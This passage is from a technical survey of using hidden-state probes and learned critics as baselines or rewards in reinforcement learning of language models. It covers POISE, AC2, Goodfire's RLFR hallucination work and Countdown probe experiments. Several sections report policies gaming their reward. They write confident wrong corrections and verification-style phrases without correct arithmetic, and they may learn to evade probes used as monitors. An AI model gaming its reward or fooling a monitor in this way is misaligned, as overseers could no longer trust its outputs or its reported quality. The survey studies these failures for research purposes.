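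POISE's lead over PPO is less convincing. On Qwen3-4B, it comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, where PPO averages 13.5 and POISE 22.3. On the other 15 benchmarks, PPO is slightly ahead on average. On OLMo-3-7B, two science benchmarks account for the whole lead. The scores have no error ranges, so the safest reading is that POISE roughly matches PPO without training a second model.

A separate experiment trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics and tested it on seven competitions, averaging over 32 samples per problem.

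| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8% |
| POISE without the swap | 1 | 40.7% |
| POISE with prompt features only | 1 | 47.5% |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |

The version that uses only prompt features needs no swap, since the prompt's hidden states don't depend on the response. It does fairly well and can cover twice as many prompts as full POISE. The version that uses all the features but skips the swap scores almost seven points lower, because it uses each response's own score as its baseline, which breaks the independence condition.

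The toy policy shows how this slows learning. Suppose a probe that reads the response gives 0.8 to the correct answer and 0.2 to the wrong one. The advantages are then 0.2 and −0.2, so both updates are 0.1, where a valid baseline would give an average of 0.25. A perfect probe would give 1 and 0, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The more accurately a probe judges the response it reads, the more it slows learning. The version without the swap sampled only one response per prompt, so its probe presumably had to learn from that response's own reward, which would make the problem worse.

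Without the swap, the policy also learns a different objective. The expected update follows the gradient of E[R − s(y)] instead of E[R], where s(y) is the probe's score for response y. This rewards correct answers that the probe scores low, and more generally anything that lowers the probe's score. GRPO includes each response's own reward in its baseline, but this is harmless by comparison because it shrinks all advantages by the same factor.

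These experiments were fairly small. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for two days and OLMo-3-7B for six, on four GPUs each, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They leave much longer training to future work, so it is unclear whether the regressor would stay accurate as the policy moves further from its starting point. POISE also gives every token in a response the same advantage, and they have tested it only with rewards from automatic checks, not with the noisier scores of a language model judge.

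### Why the policy has no reason to raise the score

If the policy writes a phrase that pushes the probe's score close to 1 whether or not the answer is correct, training with POISE doesn't favor the phrase. The advantage of a response containing it is that response's reward minus the *other* response's score, and the phrase affects neither. The phrase lowers the other response's advantage, but that response was sampled independently, so by the proof above the effect averages out to zero. The program also treats the score as a fixed number when it updates the policy, so no gradient passes through the probe to push the hidden states toward a higher score.

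The probe's mistakes therefore slow training but don't change its goal. If the phrase became common for some other reason, the scores would be less informative and the updates noisier until the regressor adapted. The argument is exact only for the plain policy gradient. POISE, like PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy, which changes the average update somewhat. A sound baseline also doesn't correct for a flawed verifier. If a program passes the tests by hardcoding the expected outputs, its reward is 1 and training still reinforces it.

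### Letting the critic replace the reward

Besides using the critic's prediction as a baseline, PPO can use its later predictions to estimate the advantage. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage relies on them. With λ = 1, the advantage of a token is R − V(s), the observed reward minus the prediction just before that token. With λ = 0, it is the temporal-difference error from the discussion of guided search, V(s′) − V(s), which contains no observed reward until the response ends. Lower values of λ usually reduce noise, but they let the critic's errors change the direction of the update.

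Relying on the critic a little can help. Venkatraman and colleagues got higher rewards in a test with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. At the lower setting, the final reward keeps about 40% of its weight at the first of 8,192 tokens. Relying on the critic more heavily is riskier, because extra rollouts average out noise but not the critic's bias. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO eventually overtook PPO in six of seven settings where PPO relied heavily on its critic. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) similarly reports that, for rollouts the program had cut off early, treating future reward as zero worked better than using the critic's estimate.

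One reason for caution is that critics can be poor at recognizing progress within a response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of success at several points in each response by sampling continuations, then checked whether a standard PPO critic correctly predicted a rise or fall between neighboring points. The critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance. Such errors add noise when the critic is only a baseline, but with λ = 0 they determine which steps the policy learns to repeat.

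*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses λ = 0 for part of training. Its critic is not a probe but the policy itself, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model receives a prompt with the problem and a partial solution, and answers with a value such as 0.6. The same weights learn both to write proofs and to evaluate them.

The AC2 method cuts an earlier rollout at a random point and has the policy write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. If a continuation finishes the proof, it gets its actual reward. Otherwise, the critic's value for the unfinished text replaces the reward, and the advantage is that value minus the group's average. For example, if four continuations are valued at 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.5 and the first one gets an advantage of 0.3. The update then makes the first continuation more likely, even though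 AC2 never completes it and it may lead to a wrong proof.

This loses the protection that a baseline offers. The expected update now raises the critic's value for the text, so the policy gains from anything the critic overrates. The critic also trains partly on its own predictions, since its target for the starting text is the average value of the 16 continuations. Its errors can therefore persist without any observed reward to correct them. Subtracting the group's average removes an error shared by all the continuations, but not one that favors some of them.

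Wen and colleagues add safeguards to limit these errors. The critic can replace the reward on a problem only if

- its average error over the last five training steps is below 0.20,
- its last measured error on that particular problem is below 0.18, and
- the policy has already solved the problem at least once.

The critic's prompt also includes a correct solution from an earlier rollout. On a quarter of the problems that meet the conditions, the program still completes every continuation and uses the actual rewards, which corrects the critic and shows how accurate it is.

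With these safeguards, AC2 outperformed GRPO on 60 olympiad-level proof problems, with a best average score of 20.57% against GRPO's 18.50%. It passed GRPO's best score with about 40% of the computation for generating text, not counting the critic's evaluations or the training updates. A language model graded the proofs, producing both the "actual" rewards in training and the test scores.

The check on individual problems seems to be essential. A variant that relied on the critic for every problem once its overall error was low enough scored 13.1% after 40 steps, compared with 15.3% for a similar run that kept the check. At that point, only 18% of the sampled problems met all the conditions. Leaving out the completed continuations did less harm, with a best score of 18.66%.

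The critic's errors were large early on. At step 40, in groups where it valued all 16 continuations, it overestimated the average reward by 0.18. By step 160, it underestimated the average by 0.07. At step 80, advantages based on the critic had a correlation of only 0.39 with those based on actual rewards, so many individual updates probably went in the wrong direction, even though the run worked well overall.

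The safeguards also limit where the method applies. Measuring the critic's error on a problem requires complete rollouts from an earlier visit, so training has to return to the same problems several times. If the dataset is so large that the policy sees each problem only once, no problem could pass the check. POISE can train on such data because every response it learns from has an observed reward.

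## Using the probe's score as the reward

AC2 can correct its critic because a grader scores complete proofs throughout training. For many tasks, such grading would cost too much. A long answer about a historical figure may contain dozens of factual claims, and checking each one requires a person or a language model to search for evidence. A training run can need millions of these checks.

The expensive grader labels a large set of responses once. Researchers then train a probe to predict those labels from hidden states and use its predictions as the reward. They call this *amortizing* the grader, because the expense of labeling is spread over all later uses of the probe.

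Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions chosen to elicit many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, split the answers into about 5 million claims and checked each claim twice with web search. Of these claims, 65% were supported and 23% were unsupported, which counted as hallucinations. The remaining 12% had too little evidence or got conflicting verdicts.

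### From a doubtful claim to a reward

Training uses four probes and proceeds as follows:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. A localization probe marks the pieces of text that make a checkable claim.
3. A classification probe estimates the chance that each marked claim is false, and flags those that score at least 0.7.
4. For each flagged claim selected for training, the policy writes 32 *interventions* in a separate context. In each one it chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then writes a short text that does so.
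5. A retraction probe scores the retractions, and a correction probe scores the corrections.
6. The program updates the policy, using the average reward of the 32 interventions as the baseline, as in GRPO.

The probes are small attention networks that can combine information from many tokens, so they are more complex than the linear probes in most of the earlier examples.

Retractions and corrections have separate reward probes because a successful retraction only requires the model to identify what is doubtful and withdraw it, while a successful correction also requires a true replacement. Before training, Gemini judged 69% of Gemma's retractions of false claims successful, but only 15% of its corrections.

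Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product:

reward = legibility × substance × p,

where p is the relevant probe's estimate of the chance that the intervention succeeds. The original Gemma judges legibility and substance by reading the text, and each judgment is a yes or a no. In the detailed rules, an illegible or badly formatted intervention gets −0.2. An intervention gets 0 if it is vague, refers to the grading setup or does something other than the chosen action. For the rest, the reward is

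correction: p, limited to the range 0.1 to 0.95

retraction: 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ limited to the same range.

A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can earn at most 0.65. The penalty λ starts at 0 and changes at each step according to

new λ = λ + 0.2 × (r − 0.4),

where r is the share of retractions among the valid interventions. If 90% are retractions, λ rises from 0 to 0.1. A retraction with p = 0.8 then earns 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.46, while a correction with the same p earns 0.8.

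Without such a penalty, the policy could learn to retract everything, and early in training it nearly did. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted 50% of the false claims that the probes had caught and fixed fewer than 3%. By step 96, after λ had presumably grown, the retraction rate had fallen to 21% and the fix rate had risen to 10%. When training ended at step 360, the policy retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

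The reward also does nothing to favor standing by a true claim that the classification probe has flagged by mistake, and λ doesn't address this. The rules give points only for retractions and corrections, and Prasad and colleagues trained both reward probes only on claims that Gemini had judged false. The original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims flagged by mistake, depending on the run. The trained policy maintained almost none, so it withdraws or rewrites about one true claim per answer.

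### Reading the reward from a frozen copy

To compute p, the program feeds the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applies the probe to that copy's hidden states, so the score is a fixed function of the text. If the program used the policy's own hidden states, training could change how the policy represents a false correction, and the score might rise without any change in the words. The frozen copy prevents this but requires an extra pass through a 12-billion-parameter model.

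The frozen copy does not protect against text that misleads the probe. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty signed in 1923. One correction says 1923 and scores 0.6. Another says 1924, in a more confident style that happens to raise the probe's score, and scores 0.8. Training makes the wrong correction more likely, whichever model the hidden states come from. Such an error changes what the policy learns, unlike in POISE, where the score is only a baseline.

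Prasad and colleagues rely on the legibility and substance checks to keep the text natural, along with a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy. They replace the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so in the second half of training the penalty no longer directly limits drift from the original Gemma.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58%. This figure is for the trained policy used together with the probes, which keep flagging claims after training. When a claim is flagged, the policy writes 32 interventions. The program finds the most common action among them, then inserts into the answer the intervention with that action that the probe scores highest. The policy continues writing from there.

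The table shows the average number of false claims per answer on the test questions, calculated from the paper's detailed results. An answer contains about 64 claims in total.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With interventions inserted in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

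Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 points. These are a side effect, since the reward applies to the interventions and not to the original answers. The policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

The 35 points come from what the policy writes after an intervention. Later claims no longer build on the corrected error, and the policy may also become more careful once its answer contains a correction. Much of this effect requires no reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's own account of the work, *Features as Rewards*, inserting the original Gemma's interventions already gives a reduction of 24.9 points.

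The last 13 points depend on the localization and classification probes, which Prasad and colleagues together call the monitor. With interventions inserted, 85% of the monitor's flags are correct (its precision), and it catches 56% of the false claims (its recall). The policy fixes 22% of the false claims the monitor catches and properly retracts another 36%. The calculation then deducts the true claims that the policy wrongly changed. A fixed or retracted claim stays in the answer, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and the correction or retraction. A reader therefore still sees about 9.6 false claims per answer, about three of which come with a valid correction or retraction.

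Weaker versions of the system show how much each part matters. As before, the totals for the original Gemma and for single interventions inserted in the text come from the detailed results.

| Version | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma, interventions inserted | 31% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, interventions inserted | 39% |
| RLFR, interventions not inserted | 31% |
| RLFR, one intervention per claim, inserted | 57% |
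| RLFR, best of 32, inserted | 58% |

Reinforcement learning on the probe's score accounts for most of the gap between 31% and 58%. After training, choosing the best of 32 interventions adds only about one point. Prasad and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version on the same interventions they had used to train the reward probes. It wrote better interventions than the original model but made just as many false claims in its ordinary answers. They evaluated it with only one random seed.

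Gemma's written judgments were a much worse guide than the probes. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 interventions for each caught claim, then chose among them using either the probes' scores or Gemma's rating of each one from 1 to 10. Choosing by the probes' scores resolved 34% of the false claims and choosing by Gemma's ratings resolved 22%, compared with 17% for a single intervention. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the policy hallucinate more.

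Prasad and colleagues take the selection result as evidence that Gemma's hidden states contain a good ranking that it can't express in words. But the reward probes were also trained on more than 600,000 interventions graded by Gemini, while Gemma rated the interventions without that training. It would be fairer to compare the probes with a version of Gemma fine-tuned to predict Gemini's grades.

### Side effects and cost

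On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably not due to chance. The other nine scores moved by a point or less. Some of them are weak evidence, because the testing software gave the original Gemma only 23.3% on MATH, where Google reports 83.8%, and a grader that misses so many correct answers could also miss a change in ability. When Gemini compared 999 pairs of long answers without inserted interventions, it chose the trained policy's answer 508 times and the original model's 491 times.

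Inserted interventions occasionally ruin an answer. One question asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. The policy first made a correct fix, then wrongly retracted its claim that the case existed. After that, it kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found such derailments in about 3% of answers. They expect that a stronger model and training with inserted interventions would prevent them.

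They estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818:

12.43 hours × 128 GPUs × $2.40 per GPU-hour = $3,818.

Using Gemini with web search for the same rewards would have cost an estimated $344,064:

32,768 interventions × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064.

The probe is thus about 90 times cheaper per reward. Goodfire's own account gives a still lower cost, about $2,500 for all 360 steps.

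These figures leave out the cost of labels for training the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and then graded about 660,000 interventions. At one paid search per request, that costs roughly $60,000, so the saving for a single training run is closer to fivefold than ninetyfold. The larger ratio applies to later runs that can reuse the same probes. The estimate for Gemini is also conservative in that it counts only the searches, not the text that Gemini would read and write.

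### Whether the probe survived training

A probe used as a reward can become useless after training if the policy has learned to exploit it. To test for this, Prasad and colleagues had the trained policy write 32 interventions for each caught claim, then ranked them with the probe twice, once using the frozen model's hidden states, as in training, and once using the policy's own. Gemini graded the selected interventions as resolving 55.5% of the false claims when the ranking used the frozen model's hidden states and 55.3% when it used the policy's. The paper's main text describes a single-seed test, but the appendix lists three seeds, all with similarly small differences.

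Users can therefore run the reward probes on the trained policy itself, without keeping a second copy of Gemma in memory. Goodfire concludes more broadly that training changed the policy's behavior far more easily than its representations. The experiment can't support this comparison because the reward came from the frozen copy, so a change in the policy's hidden states didn't affect the reward unless it also changed the text.

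The test was also unlikely to reveal a problem. A single intervention from the trained policy already resolved 52% of the caught claims, so choosing among 32 added only three points. Before training, the same selection raised the figure from 17% to 31%. The gain may be smaller after training because the policy's 32 interventions are very similar, or because the policy has learned to write interventions that score well whether or not they are right. Comparing the probes' AUROC on interventions from before and after training would help separate these explanations. Agreement between the two rankings would not help, because text that misleads the probe on one set of hidden states may well mislead it on the other.

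Gemini's grades during training are better evidence. The policy trained on the probes' scores, and the share of caught claims that it resolved, as judged by Gemini with web search, rose from 17% to 52%. So the score was still rewarding real improvement after hundreds of steps. But Gemini also produced the labels for the probes, using the same grading instructions. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes would learn to reward it, the policy would learn to write it, and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of Gemini's labels by hand, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

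The monitor also kept working on the trained policy's hidden states. Without inserted interventions, it caught 62% of the false claims before training and 61% after. This is a less demanding test because the monitor's scores were never part of the reward.

The task may have made honest improvement easy, because a policy can earn a good reward by admitting uncertainty, which takes no new knowledge. On Countdown puzzles, by contrast, training a model on a correctness probe's score lowered its accuracy by 25 points. Prasad and colleagues accept that the policy might learn to evade their probes under stronger optimization. Rosa Del Mar's *Probe Based Hallucination Reduction And Monitorability Constraints* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Goodfire's statements, reports that harder training made the model incoherent before it showed any sign of evasion. If so, incoherence limits how hard a model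 can be trained on the reward, and it's unclear whether a model that stayed coherent would have learned to evade the probes.

An experiment from April 2026 suggests checking with new probes as well as old ones. *grokking in multi probe dpo when the model learns something* describes training a 27-billion-parameter model to prefer answers that scored low on two probes, one for hallucination and one for weak reasoning. It concludes that a model can look safe on the probe used in training while its behavior shifts in directions that the probe doesn't measure, so evaluators need to train new probes afterward. That method learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it may not behave like RLFR. But the RLFR test has the same gap. It shows that the old reward probes rank the new policy's interventions about equally well from either set of hidden states, but it doesn't show that they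 capture every relevant change.

### Reproductions

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Silico, an AI research agent for studying and modifying models, for $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam. The company's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, advertises RLFR's cost savings alongside Silico. In the podcast, Balsam is fairly cautious about training on probes. He calls the evidence mixed, since models sometimes evade the probe and sometimes don't, and suggests that probes might keep working through training on preference pairs but not through long reinforcement learning runs. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the practice against Goodfire's critics.

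In August 2026, Goodfire announced that its tool Silico had reproduced RLFR. This is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on one team's undocumented choices, but Goodfire developed the method, ran the reproduction and sells Silico.

An independent project tested a method related to RLFR, but not RLFR itself. *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* reports training Qwen3.5-4B on grade-school mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one computed at every token from features of the hidden states. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64% to 83%, while a version that used the same features to score whole responses reached 76%. The first 232 training steps, at a lower learning rate, brought no improvement. Because the answer key supplied part of the reward throughout, the 19-point gain can't be credited to the internal features alone. The experiment also didn't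 test the features on tasks where answers are hard to check, which is where RLFR is meant to be used.

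## How optimization breaks the link between probe score and success

RLFR's reward still tracked real improvement after hundreds of training steps. In a smaller experiment on number puzzles, a policy trained on the score of a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 got much worse within 100 steps. A probe's initial accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a policy trains on its score, and a simple model shows why.

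### A score with three parts

Suppose that a probe's score S for a response is the sum

S = Q + C + Z.

Q is the true quality of the response, C is the effect of a style that usually goes with quality, such as orderly steps or a confident tone, and Z is independent noise. Picking responses with a high S tends to pick high values of all three. If the parts jointly follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

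E[Q | S = s] = s × (Var(Q) + Cov(Q, C)) / Var(S).

Var measures how widely a quantity varies, and Cov measures how strongly two quantities vary together. If Q, C and Z each have a variance of 1 and Cov(Q, C) is 0.5, then Var(S) is 4. On average, a response that scores 2 gets 0.75 from quality, 0.75 from style and 0.5 from noise. A response that scores 4 gets twice as much from each, so the average gap between score and quality grows from 1.25 to 2.5.

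*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the noise-only version of this formula. In both versions, quality rises with the score, but more slowly than the score does, so errors of this kind can't make higher scores go with worse answers. Gao and colleagues think declines in quality mostly happen because optimization produces responses unlike those the scorer learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a policy may learn to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

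*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible responses, each scored as 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times style.

| Response | Frequency | Quality | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On ordinary samples, this score has a correlation of 0.88 with quality, but best-of-n returns C whenever C is in the pool. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.76 with 16, 0.54 with 64 and 0.40 with 256.

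Not every flawed score produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n works as well as before. Depending on which responses the errors favor, selection can help throughout, help and then hurt, or hurt from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows.

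### How far best-of-n can move a policy

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as before. In the example, 16 samples raise the frequency of C from 2% to 28%, whereas training could raise it to almost 100%.

The usual measure of the distance between a new policy π′ and the original π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π′(y) ln(π′(y) / π(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is 0 for identical policies, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, suppose that all scores differ and each single response is unlikely. Let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given one, so u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample. For the best of n samples, u has the density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio π′/π. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, which gives

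KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier work treated as exact, is an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n never moves it by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. In the example with A, B and C, 16 samples move the policy by about 1.0 nat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to other measures of divergence.

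Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing penalized it. But equal divergence doesn't mean equal pressure on the score. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same gain, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a lot. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

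### Reward-model overoptimization

Measuring how true quality changes under optimization normally takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

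The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets the size of the gains and β sets how quickly losses build up. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

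Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score available at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning did, however, reach a higher peak gold score than best-of-n when Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal proxy scores.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports one for methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows, but it keeps rising when the scoring is more pessimistic.

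Rewards that come from the model itself have the same problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded models for confidence or for agreement among their own answers, without an answer key. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method. Such rewards make a model more certain of the answers it already favored, which helps only if those answers are mostly right. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the starting model, but training on small datasets avoided the decline.

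Optimizing against a score can produce text that is degenerate or only looks impressive. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the scores of a supervised process reward model started writing empty or extremely short responses after about 30 iterations. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. The legal-reasoning result roughly fits the three-part model, with style growing at the expense of quality.

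A policy can also exploit its reward while true success is still rising, so watching only for a drop in success can miss the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) describes training a simulated robot on a learned visual reward. All five runs raised the success rate, but they also raised the rate of failures in which the robot handled the wrong object. Five runs that instead used the simulator's record of success as the reward improved at least as much without increasing these failures.

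The newest scaling law concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K).

Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization brings no gain and risks a loss. Experiments tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, and the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%, so a score becomes safer to optimize only slowly as data is added. The result may not carry over exactly to a probe in a real training run, because it concerns preference comparisons and the experiments imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses.

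### The Countdown probe as a selector

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tried one probe in several of these roles. The paper is a project report for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, and most of it covers a single model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model's task is Countdown, which involves combining three or four numbers, each used exactly once, to reach a target. The verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else. Because the verifier is exact, it is easy to see when the probe's score and real success diverge.

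Yeung and Ramaswamy took a model fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it for 100 steps by reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward. Their probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 held-out puzzles, its pooled AUROC was 0.98 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.90 for a separate probe on the fine-tuned model. AUROC within individual puzzles averaged 0.93 and 0.88, respectively. Their probe can therefore compare answers to the same question, unlike Xi and colleagues' trivia probe.

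The probe worked well as a selector. Choosing the response it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy, as measured by the verifier, from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling one response at a time and stopping at the first score above 0.95 gave 67.5% accuracy with an average of 6.3 samples. When the system withheld the lower-scoring half of its responses, 98% of the rest were correct. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, best-of-16 selection raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

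Many of the test responses contained several answers, which Yeung and Ramaswamy trace to a mismatch in how the evaluation software recognized the end of a response. They therefore report accuracy sometimes for the first answer and sometimes for the last. The model occasionally replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. In those 490 cases, the average score from a similar probe fell from 0.86 at the correct answer to 0.15 at the wrong one. Choosing among the answers within a response gave 66.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for always using the last answer and 67.1% for a perfect choice.

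Selecting actions by internal features doesn't always help. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested this in simulation on Octo-Base, a robot-control model. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into component features, to find features associated with success. A program then sampled short sequences of actions and carried out the one that scored highest on these features. The chosen sequences scored far above randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random selection. It succeeded in three with the study's sampler without reranking and in all four with the unmodified model. Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but there is no sign that the higher scores helped.

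### The same probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy next trained the policy on the Countdown probe's score alone, for 100 steps from each of two starting points. They logged the verifier's results without using them in training.

| Step | Probe score, RL-trained start | Verifier, RL-trained start | Probe score, fine-tuned start | Verifier, fine-tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
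| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The probe was trained on the RL-trained model's responses. When optimization against the probe started from that model, accuracy held up for about 20 steps before the probe's scores and the verifier's diverged. When it started from the fine-tuned model, whose responses were less like the probe's training data, accuracy had already dropped by step 20. The fine-tuned model could have improved a lot, since 100 steps of training on the verifier's reward had nearly doubled its accuracy.

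The size of the drop depends on the measure. In the training log, the drop is 25 points for the RL-trained start and 13 for the fine-tuned start. In a separate test of first answers, accuracy fell 31 points for the RL-trained start (from 55.0% to 23.6%) and 22 points for the fine-tuned start (from 29.0% to 7.3%). The report's headline figures of 25 and 22 points combine the first number from the log with the second from the test. The log may include the verifier's partial credit of 0.1 for readable wrong answers. A policy that is right 7.3% of the time and always readable would average 0.166, which matches the last value logged for the fine-tuned start.

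The KL divergence reached 0.37 in one run and 0.54 in the other. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't state whether these figures are per token or per response, so we can't compare them with the 1.8 nats for best-of-16. Even if the units matched, the comparison would be a poor guide to how strongly each method optimized the score.

### What the policy learned to write

The trained policies still wrote reasoning that looked careful. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, one policy answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

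Yeung and Ramaswamy measured the style by checking each response's reasoning for seven kinds of marker, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore" and claims to have verified the result. Responses from the RL-trained model contained an average of 2.0 kinds, and the number of kinds had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. When training on the probe's score started from the fine-tuned model, the resulting responses contained an average of 4.3 kinds, and the correlation was 0.03. All of these responses contained at least three kinds, compared with 15% of those from the RL-trained model.

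This fits the three-part model well. Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to have this style, so a probe could score them highly partly for the style, and the policy could then produce the style without the arithmetic. But the evidence is only correlational, and the correlation would shrink somewhat anyway once nearly every response had the style and few were correct. A more direct test would be to add the phrases to a fixed set of wrong solutions and check whether their scores rise.

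The policies also reached high scores in different ways. The policy initialized from the RL-trained model learned to write many answers in one response, while the one initialized from the fine-tuned model learned to write one answer early. A filter that blocks one of these behaviors might not block the other.

### Steering before and after

Before using the probe as a reward, Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether steering along its weights changed the model's answers. They pushed the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, let the model write its answer, and compared the result with that of an equally strong push in a random direction. They repeated the test after training the RL-trained model further on the probe's score. Without steering, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 23.7% over this further training.

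| Strength of push | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

At strength 1.0, steering along the probe direction scored 2 points higher than steering along a random one before training, and 8 points higher after. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training on the score turned a direction that only predicted success into one that partly controls it. As a control, they steered the trained policy along another direction that also predicts correctness but was not used in the reward. This scored 1.5 points lower than the random direction.

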